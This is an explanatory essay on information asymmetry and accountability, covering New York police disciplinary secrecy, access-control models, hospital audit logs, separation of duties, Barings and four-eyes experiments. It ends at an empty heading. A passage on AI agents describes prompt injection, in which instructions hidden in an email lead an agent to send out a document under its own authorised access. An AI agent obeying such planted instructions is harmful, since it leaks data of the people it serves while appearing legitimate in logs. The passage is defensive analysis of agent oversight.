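# Information asymmetry and accountability in the oversight of organisations and AI systems

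## What an overseer must know to hold someone to account

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that another does not. It arises wherever someone acts for others or under their supervision. For example, an employee knows more about the day's work than the manager does, and a company knows more about its products than the regulator. The *actor* is the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct someone oversees. The *overseer* is the party entitled to check that conduct and respond to it. Organisations often increase the asymmetry on purpose by limiting who can see what, which helps to protect secrets, prevent fraud and keep reviewers independent. These limits can also prevent anyone from holding the people in charge to account.

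A New York law on police personnel files had both effects. Section 50-a of the state's Civil Rights Law, passed in 1976, made the files confidential unless the officer consented or a court ordered disclosure. Prosecutors, grand juries and government agencies could still obtain them for official work. Supporters wanted to stop defence lawyers from using old complaints to discredit officers when they testified, and a police association complained of harassment. A special prosecutor objected that the public would lose sight of how its servants performed. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's top court, reviewed this history in *Daily Gazette Co. v. City of Schenectady* (1999), when it refused two newspapers the disciplinary records of 18 officers. The officers had admitted some involvement in an off-duty incident in which passengers on a bachelor-party bus reportedly threw eggs at a car.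 The judges reasoned that once a newspaper had printed the names and punishments, anyone could use them against the officers.

But the files also recorded what police managers did about misconduct, so the law hid that too. In New York City, an independent agency called the Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints against officers and usually prosecutes the most serious ones before a hearing officer who works for the police department. The police commissioner has the final say. ProPublica's *What It Looks Like When the New York City Police Commissioner Has Unchecked Power* (2020) counted about 600 cases from 2014 to 2018 in which the board had sought the most serious kind of disciplinary action. The commissioner departed from the board's position in at least 260 of them, and in nearly 40 of those the officer received no discipline. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's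 *A Review of the New York City Police Department's Implementation* (2024) found that, until April 2019, the commissioner often changed a penalty without giving a reason.

The figure of 260 does not prove that commissioners were protecting bad officers. The board itself concluded in 2018 that it had recommended different penalties for similar allegations, and the department pointed out to its critics that circumstances differ from case to case. But those circumstances were recorded in sealed files, so outsiders could not tell whether a departure from a recommended penalty was justified or a favour.

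### What each step of accountability needs

Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in public administration research. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to an overseer (Bovens's word is "forum"), the overseer can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The overseer needs different information for each of these steps.

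An actor's explanation is useful only if it covers what the actor did, by what procedure and with what result. The overseer also has to know whom to ask, which is hard in large organisations because many people handle a decision and some leave before the results of their choices show. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

To question an actor's account, an overseer needs something to compare it with, such as a record, a witness or a second set of figures. Otherwise the overseer can only ask whether the account is consistent. New York's police commissioners began recording their reasons for disciplinary decisions more regularly in 2019, but the Commission to Combat Police Corruption found many of the explanations from 2020 and 2021 perfunctory. A typical explanation was that the proposed penalty was excessive for the misconduct, with no specific facts that anyone could dispute.

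To judge, the overseer needs a standard and some knowledge of comparable cases. After the police department published a table of penalty ranges in January 2021, readers could at least see whether a given punishment fell within the range. Consequences depend on the finding reaching someone with power, who need not be the overseer. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition of accountability, since an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Andrew Kun (2025) applied the same definition to AI systems and also concluded that there is no accountability without sanctions.

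Publishing a record is therefore not enough for accountability, because even thousands of readers may have no standing to demand an answer. New York is a fair test because its legislature repealed section 50-a in June 2020 but left the police commissioner's powers unchanged. The New York Court of Appeals held in *Matter of NYP Holdings, Inc. v. New York City Police Dept* (2025) that the repeal opened older files as well. After the repeal, ProPublica reported on an officer who had grabbed a protester by the hair, which the review board considered misconduct. Edward Caban, then commissioner, took over the case before it could go to trial, decided in private that the force was reasonable, and ordered no discipline.

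### Hidden action and hidden information

Suppose a plumber works on a boiler while the homeowner is out, and bills for four hours. The homeowner cannot tell whether the plumber worked for all four hours or worked for two and then sat in the van. Economists call it *hidden action* when an actor does something that the overseer cannot observe. A camera in the boiler room would solve the problem by showing the homeowner how long the plumber worked.

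Now suppose the plumber reports that the boiler is past repair. Watching the whole visit would not help the homeowner much, because only the plumber knows what is wrong with the boiler. This is *hidden information*, where the actor knows a fact that bears on the decision and the overseer does not. A second plumber might help, or a rule that requires the first one to disclose the fault and show the evidence.

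An officer's conduct during a street stop is hidden action for everyone who was not there. Under section 50-a, the officer's complaint history was hidden information for the public, though not for the commissioner. With AI systems, either the developer or the customer may know more. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Information Flow* (2024) gives the example of an employer who buys an AI system to help with hiring and may need to know whether the people in its training data resemble the firm's own applicants. The developer is better placed to know that. But the developer of an image generator may not know how its customers have adapted it or what harm has resulted.

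### Three devices and what they restrict

*Access control* means rules on who may read, change or run what, usually enforced by a computer system. Section 50-a was a paper version, with a short list of people who could open a file and a procedure by which a judge could add others to the list.

*Separation of duties* divides a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. It restricts powers but need not restrict knowledge. A clerk may know everything about a payment and still lack the authority to release it. In New York police discipline, the board prosecutes, the hearing officer judges and the commissioner decides. This division offers limited protection when the final decision-maker can overrule everyone else without having to give a reason.

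A *transparency norm* is a law, contract term or custom about what someone must disclose, to whom and when. NTIA distinguishes two forms, "push" and "pull". In push, the holder of information sends it out unasked, as when the commissioner must publish a letter because a penalty falls outside the official range. In pull, outsiders seek the information out, as when a newspaper files a request under New York's Freedom of Information Law. Such a request only works if the requester knows roughly what to ask for.

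### Four lines of sight

Whether a restriction helps or harms oversight depends on whose view it blocks.

Misconduct goes unnoticed if an overseer cannot see what the actor does. Section 50-a, the New York law that made police personnel records confidential, mostly left overseers' access intact. The commissioner could review an officer's record before deciding a case, and prosecutors could get the file.

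The view from *actor to overseer* covers what the actor can learn about the overseer's standards, timing and reasons. Blocking this view can be good or bad. Rae Koshetz, who ran the New York department's disciplinary trials from 1988 to 2002 and later represented officers, told ProPublica that officers who cannot see how the department decided similar cases cannot tell whether it is treating them fairly. But an actor who knows exactly when the overseer will look can make things look better beforehand. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, by the economist Andrea Prat (2005), describes this problem in American mutual funds, which at the time had to disclose every six months what they held on a single day. Because managers knew the date in advance, they could rearrange the portfolio just before it and change it back just after, which a surprise date would have prevented.

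*Actor to actor* describes what people who share a task, or who are supposed to check one another, can see of each other's work and opinions. Blocking this view makes it harder for them to collude and keeps their judgements independent, but two people who each hold half of the evidence may then never put the halves together. An outside panel that reviewed the New York disciplinary system in 2018 worried that informal questions from the commissioner's office could push the department's own prosecutors towards penalties they would not otherwise have recommended. It proposed a log of all such conversations. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption learned that the department keeps no such log, although the chief prosecutor reported that a case database records most contacts.

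The remaining line runs from the *public to the overseer*, with journalists, courts and legislators often looking on the public's behalf. Section 50-a cut this line. Without it, supervisors may still find misconduct and then excuse it, and nobody can hold them to account for that. The line matters because most overseers are actors too. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, so everyone between the two ends gives an account to one party and receives one from another. A police commissioner oversees the officers and answers to the mayor and the city. Sealing one file could therefore leave the supervision of officers intact while removing most of the commissioner's.

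### Reasons for secrecy

Prat separates two defensible reasons for an overseer, or the public, to agree to see less. The first is that outsiders may also learn what the overseer learns, and misuse it. Voters accept secrecy about national defence because hostile states would read the same documents, and investors may accept it about a fund's trades because competitors would copy them. The second is that being watched can distort the actor's incentives. An expert who knows that the boss sees every decision may do what a clever expert would be expected to do and ignore private evidence that points the other way. Prat derives this second reason from a model of experts who care about their reputations. Bengt Holmström's 1979 proof that more information never hurts the overseer applies to a different setting.

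Prat also mentions the possibility that secrecy survives through inertia or because entrenched interests resist change, in which case it may benefit nobody or only the actor.

All of these reasons can lie behind a single rule, and the people who benefit from it will naturally cite the respectable ones. One way to test the rule is to ask whether a narrower restriction would protect people equally well. Section 50-a was defended as a way to stop outsiders misusing the records, and that argument had some force for the names of individual officers. Yet even the judges who upheld the secrecy in 1999 remarked that the city might black out parts of the records, which would let newspapers report on how it had dealt with the incident without exposing the officers to attack. The legislature moved in that direction in 2020, when it repealed the section and added redaction rules and privacy protections.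 *The FOIL Personal Privacy Exemption Does Not Provide a Blanket Exemption* (New York Appellate Digest, 2025) summarises a further ruling that agencies must decide document by document whether to redact or withhold complaints against officers, including unsubstantiated ones.

The information that the police department withheld unnecessarily is more telling. According to the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, the outside panel pointed out that section 50-a had never barred anonymous statistics about discipline. Several other bodies published such figures, but the department did not. Fear that named officers will be harassed cannot explain withholding totals. Inertia or a wish to avoid questions can, but we cannot tell which from the omission alone.

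### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets also differ in how aware outsiders are that something is being kept from them. David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) took up a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance but not what was said, the discussion is a *shallow secret*. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a *deep secret*. She can ask about a meeting she knows of, complain about it or look for another job. However alert she is, she can do nothing about a deep secret, because nothing prompts her to start looking. *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post on the blog Unredacted, points out that people who file freedom-of-information requests face this problem, since it is difficult to request a record that you do not know exists.

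Pozen prefers to rank government secrets on a scale from deep to shallow rather than draw a sharp line between the two. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers learned that some such plot existed, the secret would become much shallower, because their job is to object to illegal acts and they might take the objection to others.

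The New York files were a shallow secret. Everyone knew they existed, so two newspapers could sue for them. A commissioner's decisions to end cases before trial are much deeper secrets. The department does not publish them, according to *NYC Police Commissioner Prevented 54 Cops Misconduct Cases From Going to Trial*, a ProPublica investigation republished by Truthout. The review board releases the details only months later, and nobody tells the civilians who complained. The board's staff know about these decisions, but a complainant may keep waiting for a trial that will never take place.

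Shallow secrets can still do harm, though. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct, and section 50-a lasted 44 years even though the public could see that it existed. An outsider who knows that a record exists can fight for it but may not win. Still, as Pozen points out, a government can make its secrets shallower without revealing their contents, and an outsider who knows that a file exists can ask someone trustworthy to read it. Under section 50-a, for example, a judge could read an officer's file in private before deciding whether anyone else should see it.

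## Access control and the rules on who may read and change records

Under section 50-a, a judge could read a police officer's file and decide whether anyone else should see it. Most organisations now leave such decisions to software, which applies rules written in advance.

Suppose a nurse on a hospital ward wants to open a patient's record. The nurse enters a user name, then confirms it with a password or a card. *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* calls these two steps identification and authentication. Each user name must belong to only one person so that an auditor can trace an action to whoever did it. The system then checks what this nurse may do with this record, which might include reading the doctors' notes but not changing them, and allows or refuses the request. It also adds a line to the *audit log*, which others can check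 later to see who did what and when.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, one of the founding papers of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) pictured access control as a wall around each record, with one door and a guard. They wanted the guard to check every request, including those made during maintenance and recovery, and to refuse anyone without explicit permission. Refusing by default is safer because someone wrongly kept out soon complains, while nobody may notice if someone is wrongly let in.

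A system can keep a list of authorised people with each record, or it can issue tickets that open the record for whoever holds them. Tickets are quicker to check, but a holder can copy a ticket and pass it on, and soon nobody knows how many people can open the record. With a list, an overseer can see the names and remove one, and the system will refuse that person at the next attempt.

### Least privilege and roles

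Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which each party gets only the access its task requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Similarly, if only six employees could open a leaked file, investigators can start with those six.

A hospital with thousands of employees cannot work out permissions person by person, so it usually uses *role-based access control*, which attaches permissions to roles such as doctor, nurse or secretary. When a nurse moves from cardiology to surgery, an administrator should only have to swap one role for another.

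In the spring of 2014, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined how four large hospital trusts controlled access to electronic patient records. For its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, auditors watched authorised employees in 16 departments look up the records of recently discharged patients. Managers assigned roles with little thought about what each person needed. Employees lost access when the hospital stopped paying them, but no trust had a routine for removing it when someone changed jobs internally. At St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, some physiotherapists and pharmacists who treated physical illness could read psychiatric and addiction records. Some staff had access that they did not know about.

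Sweden's data protection regulator later examined eight healthcare providers, mainly to check whether they had analysed needs and risks before giving staff access to records. It fined seven of them up to 30 million kronor each, according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020).

But there is a case for broad access. The Norwegian health minister told the auditors that patients with several conditions are now treated by more staff than they used to be, so many employees need information from both psychiatry and physical medicine. A narrow access role protects patients' privacy, but it can also keep a doctor from seeing information they need.

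### Who can change the permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, O'Hara, who may not be on the list of people allowed to read file X but may be able to change the list, or change the rules about who may change it. Someone always has this power, because otherwise colleagues might be unable to open a budget file when an employee falls ill. Typically, department administrators control their own department's lists and a system administrator controls everyone's.

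Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing in such a system checks the people at the top. Outside computing, such checks often exist. In some organisations, a manager who wants to open an employee's locked cabinet must first get the key from a security office, which records this in a logbook. The police need a warrant to search a house.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the *prescript*, a rule that takes effect when someone uses higher authority to change an access control list. The system might log the person's name, delay the change by a day, or wait until a second person requests the same change or a designated outsider approves it. Logging is the weakest of these safeguards because the change still goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that a clever intruder can erase the traces of a break-in, which is one reason engineers later developed tamper-evident logs.

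### Why military secrets flow upwards

In most office systems, whoever creates a file can decide who else may read it. Armed forces do not want to leave that choice to individuals. The best-known rules for removing it, the Bell-LaPadula model, arose from US Air Force concerns about the security of shared mainframe computers, according to METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security*. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) supplied the mathematical groundwork. Bell and LaPadula added the second of the model's two rules when they went on to treat reading and writing separately.

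The model ranks people and files, for example as confidential, secret and top secret. Nobody may read a file above their own clearance, and nobody may write to a file below the level at which they are working. Without the second rule, a general could copy top-secret material into a file that junior officers read, or a malicious program running under the general's account could do it unnoticed.

Under military classification rules, information can flow up the hierarchy but not down. Suppose a lieutenant with secret clearance files a report on a failed operation, and a general reads it and writes a top-secret assessment of who was to blame. The lieutenant cannot read the assessment and may not know that it exists, in which case it is a deep secret. The general cannot put a summary of it in a secret file while working at top-secret level. The lieutenant may, however, be able to add material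 to a top-secret file without being able to read what is already there.

This helps a superior check on subordinates but makes checking the superior much harder. An overseer needs at least as high a clearance as the people it oversees, and a court or legislator without that clearance can see only what someone has chosen to release. The model allows trusted parties to be exempt from the second rule, and real organisations need people who can declassify documents. But those people often belong to the organisation whose conduct is in question, or owe their position to it.

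The two rules also protect only secrecy. They would not stop the lieutenant from adding false statements to a top-secret file. Businesses tend to worry more about false entries in their accounts, so they have turned to other schemes such as the Clark-Wilson model.

### Walls between rival clients

The Brewer-Nash model of 1989, usually called the Chinese wall, deals with conflicts of interest. It came from finance, where British stock exchange rules with the force of law required firms to keep such walls. In this model, what a person may read next depends on what they have already read, not on their rank.

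Access can depend partly on what a person has already read. Suppose a consultancy advises two banks and two oil companies. It puts the banks in one conflict-of-interest class and the oil companies in another, and each consultant may see at most one client in each class. A new consultant may open any client's file. Once she has opened Bank A's, the system blocks Bank B's, but she can still return to Bank A's and open either oil company's. Opening one oil company's file blocks the other's. To apply this rule, the system must keep a record of everything she has read.

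Confidential information can leak even when reading is restricted. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and a colleague works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first consultant copies Bank A's figures into the oil company's file, the colleague can read them there. The model therefore also stops anyone who can read confidential files on two clients from writing to either client's files. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a consultant with two clients from writing up her work for either. Later designers avoided this problem by applying the rule to each program a person runs, so that she can work for one client at a time in separate sessions.

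An information barrier between two consultants who work for different banks makes oversight harder. If both banks were hiding losses in the same way, neither consultant would see the pattern. Someone needs access to both banks' information to see it, and that person could then leak the most. The same problem arises with outside evaluators who might work for two rival AI companies.

### Breaking the glass in hospitals

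Hospitals cannot predict every case in which a doctor will need a record. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass the rules in an emergency, when access matters more than privacy. Many systems therefore have a "break-the-glass" function, named after the pane over a fire alarm. The clinician typically gives a reason, the record opens, and the system logs what happened. In these cases the hospital relies on detecting improper access afterwards instead of preventing it. This is reasonable if exceptions are rare and somebody reviews them.

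Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of exceptions to its access rules. Staff overrode the rules so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered the override an exception. The log was also too big for anyone to audit. Figures from a Norwegian study of access control, cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, suggest the scale. About 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and they had opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way.

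People probably used the override so often because their ordinary permissions did not match the work they had to do, not because half the lookups were snooping. The 2009 thesis reached a similar conclusion and recommended building permissions around the course of a patient's treatment, which changes from day to day. But routine use of the override also makes abuse harder to detect, because one improper lookup no longer stands out among thousands of legitimate ones.

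The trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined in 2014 had two kinds of exception. "Activated" access opened the records of patients who were not currently under the employee's care, such as those who had already gone home. "Emergency" access also covered records across physical medicine, psychiatry and addiction treatment. Employees had to give a reason for either kind, and they complained that the ready-made reasons did not fit their work. But the systems accepted any word, or even a single character, so a later reviewer could not tell whether the need had been real. The explanations that New York's police commissioners gave for changing penalties had the same defect.

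At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used the override, the record also opened to other staff for 24 hours, including those across the divide between physical and psychiatric care. They could read it without giving a reason.

In three of the four departments that the auditors tested at Oslo University Hospital, staff said that employees had borrowed one another's user names and passwords, so some logs named the account's owner instead of the person who had looked up the record.

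### AI agents that use people's accounts

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step direction. It needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to do anything useful in a company's systems. The easiest way to provide them is to let the agent use an employee's account. If a file then disappears, the log shows the employee's name, and an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the employee deleted the file, told the agent to delete it or did not know the agent was deleting it.

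Saltzer and Schroeder called the identity that receives permissions the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now considering how to give software and AI agents such an identity. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose that systems distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user who authorised it. A log entry could then show which agent moved a meeting and which manager it was acting for.

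Such an arrangement depends on *delegated authority*, in which a person passes some of their permissions to the agent. OAuth, one of the standards NIST is considering, does this with digital tokens. A manager could give a scheduling agent a token that lets it read and change a calendar until the evening but not open any email. In many systems these tokens work much like Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets, so a thief who copies one may be able to use it. NIST plans to apply its separate guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and forgery.

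Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which does the same job every month. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can set minimum permissions when it cannot fully predict what an agent will need to do. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and a busy employee may start approving every request. If they are too broad, a mistake can do more damage. Hospitals faced much the same choice, and their staff ended up using the override every day.

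An agent can also combine information in ways that the people who set the permissions did not anticipate. For example, it might be allowed to read a sales database, a staff directory and a travel calendar, and combine them into an answer that reveals a secret merger. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of such an answer and whether the user is entitled to see it. Permissions set separately for each source cannot resolve these questions. The Chinese wall comes closer to doing so because its rules depend on what the reader has already seen.

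Another problem is *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. If the hidden text tells the agent to send out a document it already has permission to send, the action will pass the access check and be recorded in the log as an authorised agent's work for an authorised employee. To find the cause, an investigator would also need to know where the instruction came from. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and data, though their stated purpose is to help judge risks and decide what an agent may do. They also ask how to link an agent's action to a person's approval so that the person cannot later deny having given it.

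These questions come from the concept paper for a project meant to produce a practical guide. The project starts with agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Companies and other interested parties sent NIST more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk by one of the concept paper's authors.

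### Whether anyone reads the log

A log is of little use until someone reads it, even if it records the right party. Oslo University Hospital told Riksrevisjonen that its staff looked up patient records more than 100 million times a year. At ten seconds per entry, reading one year's log would take about 160 people working full time.

The hospitals checked very little of this. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks from 2011 to 2013, and St. Olavs estimated it did about ten a year. Oslo checked the logs of well-known patients twice a year, and also checked logs when a patient suspected improper access. Helse Bergen reviewed its emergency access every month but checked other access only now and then. Most of the departments the auditors visited did not know how to obtain the logs, even though the trusts' own procedures called for routine checks. Riksrevisjonen concluded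 that whether a hospital discovered snooping was almost a matter of chance.

The hospitals acted on some of the breaches they knew about. The University Hospital of North Norway dismissed two people and gave nine others written warnings over breaches recorded in those three years. Detection was the weak point, and all four trusts admitted that their methods of checking logs were unsuited to catching snoopers. St. Olavs said the cases it had uncovered began with a specific suspicion or a tip from a patient. The trusts hoped to do better with a joint project that would use statistical methods to flag unusual lookups.

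Patients have an advantage over any auditor in spotting improper access to their records, because they usually know who has treated them, may recognise the name of a neighbour or former spouse, and have a personal reason to check. Norway's public health portal now lets patients see which hospital employees have opened their record, as Helsenorge's *Patient records* explains. This does not help patients who are too ill to look, and few people could tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a laboratory doctor or a snooper.

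There may be no outsider who would think to ask about the log of a company's AI agent, because much of what the agent does, such as editing code or moving files, does not concern outsiders. The company can give a manager permission to read every entry, but the manager also needs time and a reason to read them.

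## Separation of duties and the problem of collusion

Separation of duties gives people a reason to check each other's work by making the check a required step. For example, a payment cannot go out until a second person has looked at it. Least privilege, which limits employees to the access their jobs require, would not achieve this alone, because one employee's job might include every step of a payment.

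David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought this old accounting practice into computer security. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they proposed a model for keeping business records accurate. In their main example, one employee authorises a purchase, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third records the supplier's invoice. A fourth authorises payment, but only if the other three steps are in order.

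An employee responsible for orders, delivery records, invoices and payments could order goods from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never came, enter an invoice and pay it. The books would balance, and nobody would notice until someone counted the stock in the warehouse. If four employees divide these tasks, the fraud fails at the second step because the storekeeper has seen no goods.

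### Controlling the programs as well as the people

In Clark and Wilson's model, people can change important records only through a *well-formed transaction*, an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, money that leaves the cash account must be recorded in another account, so a clerk who only lowers the cash figure puts the books out of balance. The model also requires the system to keep a list of who may run each procedure and on which records.

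Someone has to certify that a procedure does what it should. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule of separation is that whoever writes or certifies a procedure may not run it on real data. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment procedure that skips the invoice check and then run it. The rule does not stop the programmer from hiding a flaw that pays out when an innocent colleague runs the procedure, and only careful certification can catch such a flaw.

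As software takes over decisions, duties also need to be separated among the programmers. A company might let software prepare, approve and issue payments on its own. The computer scientist Ravi Sandhu (1990) argued in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* that the company should still use a separate program for each step and ensure that no one programmer can modify all three.

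Clark and Wilson admitted two weaknesses. First, their method assumes that employees who are supposed to check one another do not collude. Auditors made the same assumption in their standard disclaimers, but Clark and Wilson thought that separation had controlled fraud well in practice. Second, the model constrains ordinary users more than it constrains the officer who decides which employee may run which procedure. If that officer gave all four purchasing steps to one person, the fictitious-supplier fraud would be possible again.

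### Static and dynamic separation

A company can separate duties permanently or case by case. Under *static* separation, a clerk who prepares payment vouchers never issues cheques. Under *dynamic* separation, a clerk may do both jobs, but not for the same voucher.

Sandhu showed how a computer could enforce dynamic separation by storing each voucher's history with it. When a clerk, Tom, prepares a voucher, the system records his name beside that step. When a supervisor, Dick, approves it, the system adds his name. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name in the history and refuses, so another clerk, Harry, has to issue it. A fraud would need two clerks and a supervisor to collude. Clark and Wilson had considered dynamic separation very difficult to build, but Sandhu pointed out that a voucher passes through only a few steps, so its history takes up little space.

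Dynamic separation suits a small office because a supervisor can do a clerk's step on a voucher at lunchtime, as long as someone else approves it. Sandhu also wanted to let the returning clerk take over responsibility for the step the supervisor had done, so that the supervisor could then approve the voucher. This is convenient but weakens the check. The voucher would carry three names even though one person had done two of the steps, and the clerk might sign for figures without looking at them.

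Case-by-case allocation can also make collusion riskier. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs a step. If a dishonest clerk has one accomplice among nine colleagues, and the system picks one of the nine at random to issue the cheque, the accomplice will be chosen only one time in nine. If one clerk issued every cheque, that clerk and one accomplice could repeat the fraud every week.

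### One trader in charge of both sides at Barings

In a trading firm, the front office makes the deals and the back office confirms, records and settles them. Nick Leeson ran both at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of the British merchant bank Barings, which collapsed in February 1995. An official inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises.

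Barings had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, a business its managers considered low-risk. He also made large unauthorised bets on Japanese share and bond prices. Because he controlled the back office, he could put the losses in secret accounts and alter the records of his trades. A separate settlement team would have had its own copies of the paperwork. Leeson told his staff to shred one copy of the records for his secret account and give him the other, according to an investigators' document quoted in The Independent.

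The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They reached £827 million in late February 1995, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office (Hansard, 1995). Managers did not act on the recommendation. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the losses in December 1994.

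Other safeguards failed besides separation of duties. Barings's London office sent Leeson money without checking his requests against any known trades. Barings appeared to be lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and nobody in management asked why. Some information about the account he used to hide the losses had reached London, but nobody analysed it. The auditor in Singapore considered the subsidiary's controls satisfactory. The Bank of England relied on explanations from Barings's managers, whom Leeson had deceived with his reports.

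Barings had several overseers, but most of them depended on information from the man they were overseeing. Another overseer in London would have achieved little without checking the trades with the exchanges or asking the supposed clients what they owed.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Two checks help most when they fail independently. Suppose one approver passes a false invoice with probability *p* and another does so with probability *q*. If one approver's mistake makes the other's no more likely, both will pass the invoice with probability *pq*. Two such approvers who each miss 5% of false invoices will both miss 0.25% of them, or 1 in 400.

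If their mistakes tend to coincide, the probability is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *r* is the correlation between the mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, the two approvers in the example will miss 2.6% of false invoices, about ten times as many as before. With a correlation of 1, they will miss 5%, and the company might as well have employed only one of them.

Two approvers' failures can be correlated even when both are honest. Both may rely on the same forged delivery note, or the second may sign because the first has already signed. Collusion is the extreme case, in which the second approver has agreed in advance to approve the first's fraud.

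On this arithmetic, though, a second approver with a veto at worst adds nothing, because two approvers who always agree miss no more than one would alone. The second can make things worse only by changing how the first behaves.

### Experiments with a second pair of eyes

Many organisations call the requirement for two approvals the *four-eyes principle*. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), the economist Jan Schikora tested whether it reduces bribery in an experiment with 192 participants in Munich. They played ten rounds for real money, and their instructions did not mention corruption.

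In each round, a participant playing a firm could offer an official up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted then decided whether to return the favour. If they did, the official lost 4 points, the firm gained 16 and the public, represented by other participants or by a donation to Doctors Without Borders, lost 24. A purely selfish official would have kept the bribe and done nothing, and a firm that expected this would have offered nothing. A corrupt deal therefore required some trust, which could develop because the same people stayed together for all ten rounds.

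When officials decided alone, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time. In a version of the game where two officials decided together and each received the full tripled bribe, the success rate rose to 47%, although each official faced the same incentives as one deciding alone. When the two officials split the bribe, the rate was 42%, even though firms offered more. Splitting the bribe reduced each official's reward, but this did not fully offset the effect of deciding together.

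The rules favoured honesty because either official could veto the deal. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute, after which the deal failed unless both supported it.

If the officials had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as a lone official, roughly 6% of deals would have succeeded (25% of 25%). That estimate is somewhat low because large bribes worked more often than small ones, but even if the officials had always agreed, the rate could not have exceeded 25%. Working in pairs must therefore have changed their decisions.

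Schikora's records of the officials' first choices help to explain how. When each official received the full bribe, both supported the deal from the start in about 24% of cases. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the objector gave way. If every objector had held out, the success rate would have been almost the same as for officials who decided alone. When the officials split the bribe, objectors gave way in just over half of the disagreements.

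The messages suggest why. More than half of the 132 statements were about strategy, such as that the pair would earn nothing in later rounds if they let the firm down now. Only about 12% mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised it, an argument for cooperating with the firm usually followed in the same chat, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also bargained better than lone officials. They tended to reward large bribes and reject small ones, which gave the firm a reason to pay more.

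*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found similar results in China and Germany. In both countries, groups behaved more corruptly than individuals, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups.

Other experiments have produced results more favourable to the four-eyes principle. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when the participants played only once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In another laboratory experiment, requiring two officials to decide reduced corruption because it made the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters added intermediaries who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

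Uncertainty may explain part of the disagreement. The firms in Munich dealt with the same pair ten times and could learn what would satisfy them. But repeated play helped in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation.

The Munich officials also differed from Clark and Wilson's storekeeper in that they did the same job as each other, saw the same information, both gained from the bribe and did not risk being caught. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against having two colleagues approve a decision together than against dividing a purchase into four different jobs.

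### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

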